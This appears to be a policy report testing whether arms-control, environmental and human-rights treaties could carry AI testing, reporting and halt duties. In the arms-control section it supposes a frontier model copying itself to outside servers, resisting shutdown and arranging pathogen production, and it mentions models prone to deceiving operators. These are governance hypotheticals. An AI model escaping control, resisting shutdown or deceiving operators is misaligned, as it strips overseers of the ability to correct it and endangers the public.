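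A UN General Assembly resolution does not bind states, but the Assembly can launch treaty talks or adopt a finished text. In 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked consensus on the Arms Trade Treaty at the negotiating conference, so supporters took the text to the Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3. Some observers and former military officials want states to consider a process outside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) for autonomous weapons too, according to The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026).

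The case is mainly evidence against embedding AI governance in regimes that decide by consensus, though it is often used as evidence against embedding in general. The parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention can take many decisions by a two-thirds vote. In 2018, over Russian opposition, they let the convention's inspectors name those responsible for attacks in Syria. Moving the autonomous-weapons talks to a forum that doesn't require consensus would let willing states write a treaty sooner, but it would not make the United States or Russia join, since both voted against negotiations in a committee where they had no veto.

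### Accidents with no hostile purpose

Arms control treaties are aimed at people who want weapons, so they cover little of the harm that happens when nobody wants one. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Even if the Chemical Weapons Convention had existed then, the leak would not have breached it, because the factory held the chemical for a peaceful purpose. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The site violated the Biological Weapons Convention because it was making weapons, but a leak from a vaccine laboratory would not have been a violation.

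A frontier model that escapes its developer's control is closer to an industrial accident like Bhopal than to a weapons programme. Suppose a company trains a model for office work, and the model copies itself to outside servers and resists attempts to shut it down. The biological and chemical weapons bans would not apply, because nobody has made a prohibited agent, and the nuclear treaty would not apply either.

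If the model then arranged for a laboratory to produce a dangerous pathogen, the Biological Weapons Convention would become relevant. Under the convention, a pathogen needs a peaceful justification, so the home state would arguably have a duty to stop production even if no human had intended harm. But that duty concerns the pathogen, and it would arise only after the developer had lost control of the model.

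The talks on autonomous weapons come closest to addressing the problem of controlling AI. The Red Cross wants a ban on autonomous weapons whose behaviour people cannot predict, and it has pointed to evidence that AI can act beyond the control of its developers and users. The proposed ban had wide support, but the experts' final elements did not include it. Even if states adopted the ban, it would apply only to weapons.

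That boundary is less clear than it sounds, because the experts' definition covers any mix of weapons and technical parts "operating together" that can select and attack targets without a human operator stepping in. An earlier draft required the parts to be "functionally integrated", according to the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) warns that the looser wording could include equipment that only feeds data into an attack.

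On that reading, a commercial model that analyses images for a missile battery might count as part of a weapon. It could then need pre-deployment review under Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires parties to check whether a new weapon is lawful before they use it. The same model would not need this review if it were sold to a bank. Each government reviews its own weapons, however, and the United States is not a party to the protocol.

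Governments filled a gap in the nuclear regime with separate agreements. After the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, they adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents in five months. It requires a state to report any accident that could spread significant radiation across borders, whatever the cause, and the United States, China and Russia are all parties. The International Atomic Energy Agency, already an established organisation, hosted the talks. A duty to report serious AI incidents could follow this example, but governments moved that quickly only after an explosion had spread fallout across Europe.

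### Is AI too general for arms control?

A common objection is that arms control suits rare objects with one obvious use, such as missiles. AI models have mostly civilian uses, and anyone with the weights can copy them at almost no cost.

The bans on biological and chemical weapons show that states can prohibit the misuse of things that have many uses. Factories use phosgene and chlorine every day, and pathogens copy themselves, so states banned them for hostile purposes. States could similarly ban the use of any AI model to develop a weapon of mass destruction.

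Compliance is harder to verify when a technology has many uses. A laboratory can switch from vaccine research to weapons work with much the same equipment, which is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. A government would find it even harder to tell from a server's electricity use whether a chemist is using a model to design a medicine or a nerve agent.

A ban on a purpose also gives evaluators no reason to examine a developer that means no harm. The sample obligation depends on what a model can do, so it needs something like the chemical thresholds, which apply to every large producer. But capabilities are harder to measure than tonnes of a chemical. A model may do better on a dangerous task after further training, or once a user connects it to other software, so a model that scores just below the threshold may soon exceed it.

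Copying is a smaller obstacle than the objection implies if the duty applies early enough. Before release, a frontier model usually sits in a few data centres under one company's control, so inspectors would have few places to visit. After the developer publishes the weights, copies could be on thousands of machines. This favours applying the test and the halt before deployment, and to internal use as well, but doing so would do little about models already in circulation.

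### The sample obligation under each regime

The table sets out how far each regime could take the sample obligation.

| Host | What it could cover | United States and China | How states could add it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological Weapons Convention | tests for help with biological weapons | both parties | agreed interpretation, by consensus | nobody independent |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | tests for help with chemical weapons | both parties | interpretation, or an amendment that no party votes against | inspectors trained for chemical plants |
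| Non-Proliferation Treaty | very little beyond help with nuclear weapons | both parties, with voluntary inspections | amendment that all five nuclear-weapon states must approve | inspectors trained for nuclear material |
| New CCW protocol | AI in weapons | both in the CCW, but the United States opposes binding rules | consensus, then ratification | no inspectors |
| Export-control groups | transfers of models and chips | United States in all four, China in one | consensus, then national law | national licensing officials |

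A requirement to halt until evaluators clear a model is the hardest provision to fit into arms control treaties. If a test showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer's home state could argue that its existing duty of prevention requires it to stop the release. None of these treaties would give the state similar grounds to stop a model that had passed the weapons tests but was prone to deceive its operators.

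Arms control treaties have much broader membership than the clubs of like-minded states, but the biological and chemical conventions gained near-universal membership for bans on weapons that most governments had decided they could do without. Governments do not see frontier AI that way. American and Russian resistance in Geneva concerned weapons that their armed forces expect to use, and a halt on the most capable models would affect both military and commercial plans.

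The time needed would depend on how much states wanted to do through the host treaty. They could agree on an interpretation of the Biological Weapons Convention at a single review conference if none objected, but the CCW parties have spent thirteen years without deciding whether to write binding rules.

Only the chemical and nuclear regimes have international inspectors, and neither inspectorate was set up to evaluate software. The OPCW could hire AI specialists, but without an amendment it would have no authority to send them into a data centre to look for anything other than chemical weapons work. The biological convention has no inspectorate to expand, although AI developers already test whether their models could help someone make pathogens.

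## Environmental treaties as a host and as a model

Environmental treaties deal with unintended damage from otherwise legal activities, which arms control mostly leaves out. This supports two claims about AI. The first is that existing environmental treaties can hold AI obligations. The second, which could be right even if the first is wrong, is that states writing a treaty for AI should copy the design of the ozone treaties, the most successful environmental treaties.

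### Energy, water and minerals

The physical footprint of AI is the easiest part to place under environmental treaties. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 1.5% of the world's electricity and that their consumption would roughly double by 2030. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments report their national emissions, which already include those from the power stations that supply data centres. But each government sets its own target for cutting emissions and can decide whether to plan for data centres.

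The Espoo Convention, a 1991 agreement among mostly European states, requires governments to assess certain projects that could cause significant environmental harm in another country, and to consult that country, before approving them. The convention's list includes large power stations, major mines and schemes that extract at least 10 million cubic metres of groundwater a year. Data centres are not on the list, but a large gas plant built near a border to power one could itself require assessment.

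No global treaty governs mining in general, but the International Seabed Authority controls mining of the deep seabed beyond national waters, a possible source of cobalt and nickel. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste applies to discarded chips. Since January 2025, it has required the importing country's consent to shipments of all electronic waste.

These duties depend on megawatts, cubic metres and tonnes. A small data centre could run a model able to help someone make a pathogen without reaching any limit, and a government could meet all these duties without testing any models.

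### The duty to prevent harm across borders

Customary law may reach further than a treaty, because it binds states that have not joined one. Its rule on cross-border harm goes back to a dispute over a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, whose sulphur fumes damaged farms and forests in Washington State. In 1941 an arbitration tribunal held that a state may not let anyone use its territory in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state.

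The modern rule covers significant harm in general and requires due diligence, which means a government must make serious efforts to prevent the harm, including by regulating private companies. A government that does this has not broken the rule if an accident still happens. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice confirmed in an advisory opinion that the duty also protects the climate system.

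A government must also look for the danger in advance. The court set out the steps in a 2015 judgment between Costa Rica and Nicaragua:

1. Before an activity starts, the state finds out whether it carries a risk of significant harm to another state.
2. If it does, the state carries out an environmental impact assessment.
3. If the assessment confirms the risk, the state notifies the countries that could suffer and consults them in good faith.

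The court ruled that Costa Rica had broken its duty to carry out an environmental assessment before building a road along a border river, even though Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. A similar rule for AI would be valuable because a government would be at fault for skipping a required test, so nobody would have to wait for a disaster to hold it responsible.

It is uncertain whether the duty covers the release of an AI model. In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, drafted articles on preventing cross-border harm. They count a low probability of disastrous harm as a risk, which suits frontier AI well. But they apply only to activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences". A model that disabled a foreign power grid would have physical consequences, but the causal chain would be much longer than for fumes drifting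 over a border, and it might run through a user the developer had never met.

An older case avoids this limit. After two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in 1946, the court held in 1949 that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. The word "knowingly" is the difficulty, because a government that had never required a model to be tested could plead ignorance. It could hardly deny knowledge if it held test results showing that the model could disable power grids. The duty to assess would close that gap if it extended to software, but no international court has extended it that far.

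Even if it did, it would supply only part of the sample obligation. In a 2010 case about a pulp mill on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the court left each state to decide what an assessment must contain, so the ruling would not require independent evaluators or a common capability threshold. The court also held that Uruguay had no duty to delay construction once the negotiation period had ended, so the states at risk have a right to consultation but no veto. They would also struggle to bring a case, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction in the 1980s and China does not accept it either.

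### A new technology in the London Protocol

States that want rules more precise than customary international law can amend a treaty. The closest precedent involves the London Protocol of 1996, which prohibits dumping anything at sea except a short list of materials. The Protocol is a stricter successor to the London Convention of 1972, and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, hosts both.

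In 2007 a Californian company called Planktos announced a commercial experiment to add iron to the sea near the Galápagos Islands. Iron feeds algae, which absorb carbon dioxide and may carry it into the deep ocean when they die. The parties to the London Convention and London Protocol responded in 2008 by resolving that only legitimate scientific research should go ahead, and in 2010 they added a framework for assessing it. In 2012 a private project nevertheless fertilised the sea off Haida Gwaii, a group of islands in western Canada. Vivian and Del Savio (2024), in *The London Convention and Protocol*, attribute this to the framework's lack of binding force.

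The parties to the protocol then adopted a binding amendment on 18 October 2013. It resembles the halt in the sample obligation, because an activity on its list may not begin until a national authority has issued a permit. The authority may approve only research, after peer review and an assessment of the environmental risks. Researchers must publish their results and may not profit directly from the experiment. States that could be affected have a right to be consulted and can ask independent international experts for an opinion. Ocean fertilisation is the only activity listed so far, but the parties designed the list so that they could add others.

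Thirteen years later the amendment is still not in force. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, which now means 37 of 55, and nine had accepted it by November 2025, according to Dixon (2025), in *London Convention and London Protocol Annual Meeting LC47/LP20 meeting 2025*. The *Feeder Report 2026* (2026) from OSPAR, the commission that protects the north-east Atlantic, still lists nine acceptances. In 2013 the protocol had 43 parties, as Marine Technology News reported then, so 29 acceptances would have been enough. Three of the nine parties accepted the amendment in the year before Dixon wrote, and at that pace the other 28 acceptances would take more than nine years.

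Governments have mostly neglected the amendment rather than opposed it. Few faced proposals to fertilise their waters, so accepting it took up parliamentary time for little benefit. At the parties' 2024 meeting, Denmark said it first had to change its national law, South Africa wanted to adopt four amendments together to avoid piecemeal changes, and Nigeria cited limited capacity and language barriers (*Report of the Forty-Sixth Consultative Meeting*, 2024). The 2008 and 2010 resolutions still apply, which probably made the binding version seem less urgent.

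Meanwhile, OSPAR reports that the number of start-ups removing carbon dioxide through the sea roughly doubled between 2015 and 2020 and again by 2025. Most of the recent growth is in other techniques, such as adding alkaline minerals to seawater or sinking seaweed. The parties would like to list some of these too, but they disagree about whether they can amend an amendment that is not yet in force. Britain argued in 2024 that trying would cause confusion and could discourage further acceptances. An AI amendment that named today's training methods could fall behind the technology in the same way, and much sooner.

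The stalled amendment has had some effect. Germany and the Netherlands wrote its approach into national law without waiting for the other parties, and OSPAR found no large-scale deployment in its waters.

The London Protocol's parties have acted much faster on other matters. In October 2022 they removed sewage sludge from the materials that ships may dump, and the change took effect on 15 January 2023 for all parties except Canada, China and Finland, which had opted out. They could do this because the list is in an annex. Changes to that annex bind every government that doesn't opt out, while changes to the protocol's main articles bind only governments that actively accept them. Drafters of an AI treaty would do well to put the capability threshold and the required tests in a similar annex.

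States can also avoid waiting for slow ratification by applying a treaty change provisionally. A 2009 amendment that would let countries export carbon dioxide for storage under the seabed had only six acceptances by 2019. The parties then agreed that willing states could apply it before it entered into force. By November 2025, twelve had declared that they would, and Norway had begun operating a storage site. States that want an AI testing rule could start applying it early in the same way, though reluctant states would remain free to ignore it.

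Fast procedures do not help when powerful governments object. The IMO can tighten its rules on ship pollution through a vote followed by tacit acceptance, and in April 2025 its members agreed on a fuel standard and a price on emissions. A group led by the United States and Saudi Arabia blocked formal adoption that October, and in early December 2026 members approved a weaker text, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). They again postponed the decision to adopt it, and talks will continue in 2027, according to the World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026).

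### How the ozone treaties work

People who want to model AI governance on the ozone treaties usually start with the framework convention, which Singapore has suggested for AI. The ozone convention of 1985 left limits on chemicals to later protocols. Two months after states signed it, British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, which made the next talks much more urgent.

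In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrialised states agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals found in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Since some chemicals destroy more ozone than others, the protocol gives each one a weight. A country first multiplies tonnes by weight and adds up the results, then calculates its consumption:

consumption = production + imports − exports

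Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, which has a weight of 1, and 50 tonnes of CFC-113, which has a weight of 0.8. Its weighted production is 140. If it imports 20 weighted tonnes and exports 40, its consumption is 120, and a 50% cut would require it to reduce consumption to 60.

The drafters also made sure that the main users would be parties. The Montreal Protocol could enter into force only after ratification by at least 11 states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. It entered into force on 1 January 1989, less than four years after the convention.

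Adjustments, which need no ratification, then made the limits much stricter. In London in 1990 the parties turned the 50% cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date for industrialised countries forward to 1996. The Copenhagen change took effect in September 1993, according to the *Montreal Protocol Handbook*. The parties have always reached these decisions by consensus, so the power to outvote a minority has served mainly as a threat.

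Poorer countries had little reason to give up cheap refrigerants to solve a problem that others had caused. The Montreal Protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to pay the additional costs of switching, such as converting a factory. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's executive committee. China joined the protocol in 1991 and India in 1992, after both had pressed for money.

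The Montreal Protocol used trade limits to deal with countries that did not join. Article 4 required parties to stop importing the controlled chemicals from non-parties and later to stop exporting to them. The ban extended to some products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. A non-party was exempt if it showed that it met the same limits as the members. This exemption makes the measure easier to defend under trade law, because it targets the chemicals and not the decision to stay out.

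The pressure from trade limits grows with membership. A manufacturer can give up its sales to member countries when they buy a tenth of its refrigerators, but not when they buy nine-tenths. Every country eventually joined.

### Why the same form did less for the climate

States used the same form for climate change, with a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997. The convention, which nearly every state has joined, mostly requires them to report and cooperate. Kyoto imposed no trade limits on non-members, and Canada left in 2011 when it was on course to miss its target.

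In the Paris Agreement, negotiators chose wide membership over strict duties. Cihon and colleagues point out that they kept the legal obligations few so that the American president could join without Senate approval. Each government chooses its own target, and a committee reviews compliance but may not punish anyone. The United States still left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. That same month, President Trump announced that it would also leave the 1992 climate convention.

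This outcome fits the economist Scott Barrett's 1994 prediction that environmental agreements would be either broad but shallow or deep but narrow. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* finds that climate talks have confirmed this "with depressing regularity". The ozone treaties are the major exception, so their form alone cannot explain their success.

American interests partly explain why the United States accepted the Montreal Protocol but rejected Kyoto. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Sunstein contrasts Ronald Reagan, who ratified the Montreal Protocol after a unanimous Senate vote, with George W. Bush, who rejected Kyoto as a serious harm to the economy. Sunstein argues that each government weighed domestic costs and benefits. American officials expected the ozone limits to prevent many skin cancers at a modest price, while Kyoto looked expensive and offered the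 United States little in return.

The cost was modest partly because of how the chemicals were made and sold. A small number of companies produced CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's supply. In 1986 it said it could develop substitutes within about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments could measure the chemicals in tonnes at the factory and the border. Greenhouse gases, by contrast, come from almost every activity in every country. Many had no cheap substitute in the 1990s, and emissions from farms and forests are hard to measure.

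### Do the ozone conditions hold for frontier AI?

| Condition | CFCs in 1987 | Greenhouse gases in the 1990s | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few producers | yes | no | yes, for now |
| Substitutes | within a few years | costly in most sectors | only partial |
| Measurable quantity | tonnes | good for fuels, poor for land use | chips and computing power, but not danger |
| Main producer expects to gain from limits | yes | no | disputed |

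Frontier AI meets the first condition best, since a handful of companies train the leading models and even fewer make the most advanced chips. This may not last, because reaching a given level of capability takes less money and computing power over time. The ozone treaties' entry rule would work while production is concentrated. For example, states could agree that an AI treaty takes effect only when its members host two-thirds of the world's AI computing power. The United States hosts well over a third, so the treaty could not take effect without it.

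AI meets the substitute condition least well, because no safe substitute does everything a more capable model does. However, the sample obligation requires less than the Montreal Protocol did, because it delays a release rather than phasing anything out. Developers could keep selling their older, cleared models in the meantime, which would reduce the cost of a short halt. A long halt would cost much more, particularly for a developer whose rivals had already passed.

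Governments could count chips and estimate the computing power behind a model, but neither has the fixed relation to danger that a tonne of CFC-11 has to ozone loss. Developers could also respond to a limit on computing power by finding more efficient methods. Cihon and colleagues describe a similar side effect in the ozone regime, which encouraged companies to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, potent greenhouse gases that the Kigali amendment later covered.

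An AI catastrophe would harm the country that released the model along with everyone else, so its government has a reason to want limits. In the 1980s officials could estimate how many skin cancers ozone loss would cause, but experts disagree by orders of magnitude about the probability of an AI catastrophe. A government that dislikes the limits can therefore choose an estimate that makes them look pointless.

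The most useful part of environmental treaties to copy could be their limits on trade with non-members, applied here to models and chips. Any country whose developers passed the same tests as members' developers would be exempt. The limits would be powerful if the United States and the countries that make chips and chip-making equipment were members. If the United States stayed out, members would be threatening to cut off trade with the country that designs most of the chips.

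A fund for AI would need a different purpose, because most developing countries have no frontier developers to convert. They might join in exchange for access to cleared models or money to train their own evaluators.

### The sample obligation under environmental law

Environmental law already contains duties similar to the main ones proposed for AI: assessing an activity before it begins, warning other states and, in the London Protocol amendment that is not yet in force, banning an activity until a permit is issued. But the subject matter of these treaties limits their use for AI. A meeting of the London Protocol's parties has no mandate to regulate a model that could help someone attack a bank, and the Espoo Convention concerns effects on the environment and human health. States could apply either treaty to AI only where they could link a danger from AI to that kind of harm.

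Customary law binds both the United States and China, and both are parties to the ozone treaties, whose mandate has nothing to do with AI. The United States has not joined the London Protocol, the Espoo Convention or the Basel Convention. China has joined the London Protocol and the Basel Convention.

Customary international law applies at once, but a government could dispute for years whether it covers AI. The London Protocol's parties can change an annex in a few months, but the Espoo Convention's parties revised its list of projects in 2004 under a procedure that required ratification, and the revision entered into force in 2017. A new framework convention and protocol could be quicker than the Espoo revision if states wanted them as much as they wanted to save the ozone layer.

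Environmental treaties rely mainly on governments to report on themselves, and most respond to failures to comply with advice and money. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for phasing out CFCs, the other parties offered aid but attached conditions and restricted its exports of the chemicals. Atmospheric measurements provide a further check. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 were rising when production should have ended, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell. Atmospheric measurements could not reveal that a developer was secretly running an untested AI model.

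## Human rights treaties as a host

Human rights treaties can let people who suffer harm bring complaints themselves, while trade, arms control and environmental treaties mostly leave complaints to governments. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, a person can take a government to an international court, and the judgment binds that government. These treaties already apply when a state uses AI, because rights such as privacy and a fair hearing do not depend on the technology involved.

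### What states already owe

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights of 1966 is the main global treaty on these rights, and the European Convention on Human Rights covers similar rights for the 46 members of the Council of Europe. Under both, a state must respect rights in its own conduct, so its police may not use facial recognition in a way that arbitrarily invades privacy. It must also protect people from one another and from companies, which means regulating companies and enforcing the rules. It must provide an effective remedy when rights are violated.

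Neither treaty places duties on companies directly. In the podcast interview *Mark Chinen on International Human Rights Law* (Frazier, Chinen and Patja, 2024), Chinen, a law professor, calls this a major weakness for AI governance. He also concedes that technology companies may favour international rules because they expect them to be weaker than domestic ones.

### From a stopped benefit to a court

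Suppose a welfare office in a Council of Europe country uses an AI system to look for fraud. The system flags a single mother as high risk, an official accepts the result without checking it, and her housing benefit stops. She could proceed as follows:

1. She asks the office why it stopped the payments and what part the AI system played.
2. She appeals to a tribunal, which can restore the payments if the decision was wrong.
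3. She argues in the national courts that the system violated her rights, for example because it flagged single mothers more often without good reason.
4. If she loses her final appeal, she has four months to apply to the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg.
5. If she wins there, the court can award compensation. The Committee of Ministers, where the member governments sit, then supervises what the state does to comply, including any change to the system.

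The first step may be the hardest, because she cannot challenge a risk score she does not know about. Chinen gives automated welfare decisions as an example of AI that can leave people with very little recourse.

Campaigners in the Netherlands won a similar case without going to Strasbourg. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against SyRI, a government system that combined personal data from several agencies to predict benefit fraud. The court held that the law behind it violated the right to private life in the European Convention, partly because the government had disclosed too little for anyone to check how the system worked. The ruling stopped the whole system, so a human rights case can do more than compensate one person, but the law had already been in force for more than five years.

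### What the AI convention requires

The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) was the first binding international treaty devoted to AI. The Council is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU countries belong to it, and eleven non-member states, including the United States and Japan, helped to negotiate the treaty. According to the Council's explanatory report (2024), the drafters wanted to make existing human rights effective where AI is used, not to create new ones, and they let states rely on laws they already have.

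Each party must adopt or maintain measures on human dignity, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. It is also "called upon" to allow supervised environments for testing new systems. The wording is loose; on reliability, for instance, a party takes measures "as appropriate", and these "could include" quality and security requirements.

The rules on remedies are more specific and would help the woman in the example with her first step. Where a system could significantly affect human rights, the state must ensure that someone documents how it works and how the authorities use it. People affected must receive enough information to contest a decision, and they must be able to complain to a competent authority. But the convention does not create a court, and the Strasbourg court rules only on the European Convention on Human Rights, though it can take other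 treaties into account.

Under Article 16, states must also have measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures apply throughout a system's life, and their intensity depends on the likelihood and severity of harm. The table compares the sample obligation with the closest provisions in the Council of Europe's text.

| Part of the sample obligation | Closest provision | What is missing |
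|---|---|---|
| Independent testing above a capability threshold | states require testing "where appropriate" before first use and after significant changes | a threshold and independent evaluators |
| Reporting of serious incidents | parties exchange information about significant risks "as appropriate" | a duty to report a particular incident |
| Halt until evaluators clear the model | each state assesses whether certain uses need a moratorium or ban | a duty to stop anything |
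| Verification by other states | periodic reports and national oversight bodies | a right to inspect |

States could fill some of the gaps through guidance. In November 2025 the committee that drafted the convention adopted part of a model risk assessment method based on structured questions, according to the Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025). Experts could add questions about dangerous capabilities without changing the treaty, but no state would have to use them.

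A conference of the parties supervises the convention. Each party reports to the conference within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference can recommend how to interpret the text and help parties settle disputes amicably, but it cannot impose penalties. National bodies do most of the checking, and each party must ensure that its bodies are independent and have adequate powers, expertise and resources.

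### Companies, security and research

The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, including a developer that sells a frontier model to the public, each party must "address risks and impacts" but can choose how. It declares whether it will apply the convention's principles and obligations to those companies or take "other appropriate measures".

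Only three signatories had declared how they would deal with companies under the convention by October 2026, according to the treaty database entry *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (Overheid.nl). Norway will apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies, the EU will do the same through its AI Act, and Ukraine chose other measures. The United States and the United Kingdom can wait until they ratify to make their declarations. The Council of Europe's explanatory report includes non-binding measures among the ways to carry out the convention, so a government might argue that voluntary guidance for its frontier developers is enough.

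In October 2026 the Council of Europe also announced a cooperation agreement on human rights directly with a developer, Microsoft (Council of Europe, 2026). Such an agreement is a poor substitute for regulation by the company's home state because the company can decline to sign it.

The convention does not cover national defence. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, though these must still comply with international law. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026) bars the European Commission, which represents the EU at the conference of the parties, from discussing such activities there. A government that regards a frontier model as a strategic asset could therefore keep much of what it does with the model off the conference's agenda.

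Older human rights treaties have no such blanket exclusion. In 2021, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain's bulk interception of communications had violated the rights to privacy and free expression, even though its purpose was national security. A military or intelligence use of AI can therefore fall outside the AI convention and still violate the European Convention on Human Rights.

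The research exclusion may matter more for catastrophic risk. The AI convention does not apply to research and development on systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing them could interfere with human rights. Connecting an untested model to live public systems might meet that condition, but training the model in a closed data centre probably would not. It is also unclear whether a model counts as "available" when only the developer's staff use it. Parties are still supposed to exchange information about risks that arise in research, but they would first have to learn of those risks.

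### Twenty-one signatures and one ratification

The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. In October 2026 Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories, including the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Japan. Only the EU had ratified, on 15 May 2026, and the convention was not in force.

The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, and then a wait of at least three months. Even if the other four ratifications all came in December 2026, it would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

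Some websites report otherwise. An August 2025 update to Werner's *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) gives 1 November 2025 as the treaty's entry-into-force date and lists the United Kingdom, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified it. The treaty database lists no ratification by any of the three, and France has not signed separately from the EU.

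The EU's ratification does not count toward the three Council of Europe member states that must ratify the convention before it enters into force, because the EU is not a member state of the Council. Under the Council of the European Union's decision, only the EU itself becomes a party, because the convention overlaps with EU law. For now, the three must therefore come from outside the EU. Switzerland intends to ratify, but its government will not begin consulting on the necessary law until spring 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) from OFCOM, the Swiss communications office.

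Disagreement over voting rights could cause further delay once the convention is in force. The EU wants 27 votes in the conference of the parties, one for each of its member states. The conference must adopt its rules of procedure by consensus, so any other party could object. If the EU does not get the 27 votes, the Commission is to propose that the member states also join individually.

Few governments have signed the Council of Europe's AI convention recently. Wahl (2025), in *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*, counted 16 countries and the EU as signatories after the first year. Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania have signed since, and none of the four is home to a leading frontier developer.

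### Legitimacy and courts, at the speed of litigation

Human rights treaties already have the acceptance that a new AI organisation would have to earn. Chinen notes that virtually every country has endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and at least one of the two main treaties based on it. Governments disagree about what privacy requires, but they argue in a shared language of human rights, which even China uses to defend its record. Alain Berset, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, is quoted in a Council of Europe brochure as arguing that without agreed rules, AI will end up with people "who answer to no one".

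Courts also have an advantage over most treaty meetings because judges can rule against a government without its agreement. In the talks on autonomous weapons, one state can block a decision. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights held that Switzerland had violated the right to private and family life by doing too little about climate change, and Switzerland had no power to veto the ruling.

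That case also shows how long the process takes. The association of older Swiss women that brought it first petitioned their government in 2016, and the judgment came more than seven years later. The Committee of Ministers then had to supervise Switzerland's response. Swissinfo's *Council of Europe notes Swiss progress on climate goals* reports that the committee recognised progress but wanted more information before examining the case again. Developers replace their leading AI models within months, so a model could be several generations old by the time a court ruled on it.

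The Strasbourg court can act faster when someone faces an imminent risk of irreparable harm, by telling a government to hold off while the case continues. It does this mostly to stop deportations. In principle it could tell a government to delay the release of a model. But the applicant would need evidence of the danger to herself, and the developer would probably hold most of it.

Individual remedies suit harms with identifiable victims, such as a stopped benefit or a wrongful arrest. They work poorly for a catastrophe, because compensation cannot make up for mass death and the courts might not be working.

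### The right to life as a duty to prevent

Defenders of using human rights treaties reply that the right to life obliges states to act before anyone dies. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the 1966 covenant, said in 2018 that governments must protect people against reasonably foreseeable threats to life, including those from private actors. The committee's comments do not bind states, but lawyers and courts often rely on them.

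The Strasbourg court has reached similar conclusions in binding judgments. In 1993 methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people in the homes below it. An expert report had warned of the danger two years earlier. In 2004 the court held that Turkey had violated the right to life. It required states to regulate dangerous activities in advance, including their licensing and supervision. A government that did nothing after learning from a test that an AI model could help a novice make a pathogen would be in a similar position to the Turkish authorities.

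A 2025 judgment against Italy deals with scientific uncertainty, which is a greater difficulty for AI. Criminal groups and businesses had dumped, buried and burned waste near Naples for decades. The court found a violation of the right to life even though scientists had not established the precise effect on each resident's health. It held that this uncertainty did not excuse governments from acting. But the pollution already existed and officials had studied it repeatedly, while experts still disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is likely.

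These cases support a duty to regulate frontier models better than they support any particular regulation. Courts usually let governments choose how to protect life. A state with a voluntary testing scheme could argue that it had done enough. A judge would then have to decide whether a mandatory halt was necessary, with no treaty provision on halts to apply.

Human rights treaties also have a territorial limit. On the day of the Swiss climate ruling, the Strasbourg court rejected a complaint by six young people in Portugal against 32 other countries over their emissions. It held that those countries did not owe human rights duties to people in Portugal merely because the emissions affected them. By the same reasoning, someone in Lisbon could not sue Britain in Strasbourg over a dangerous model released by a British developer. The limit matters less if the model threatens a global catastrophe,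 because Britain would owe its own residents protection from it, and halting the model would protect people in Lisbon too.

### The sample obligation under human rights law

Human rights law can cover a wider range of dangers than the other hosts, because it applies to threats to life whether they come from a weapon, a pathogen or a model that has escaped human control. But its existing duties are too general to provide a capability threshold or a list of approved evaluators. The AI convention addresses AI directly, but its exclusions could leave out military models and systems that a developer has not released.

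Neither the United States nor China, the two leading AI powers, is fully committed to the human rights treaty regime. The United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1992, but declared that people cannot enforce its main provisions directly in American courts. China signed the covenant in 1998 but has not ratified it. Neither country lets individuals complain to the UN Human Rights Committee, and the European Court of Human Rights has no authority over either. The United States has signed the Council of Europe's AI convention, but would have to ratify it before its duties applied. China could join the convention only if invited, which would require every party's consent.

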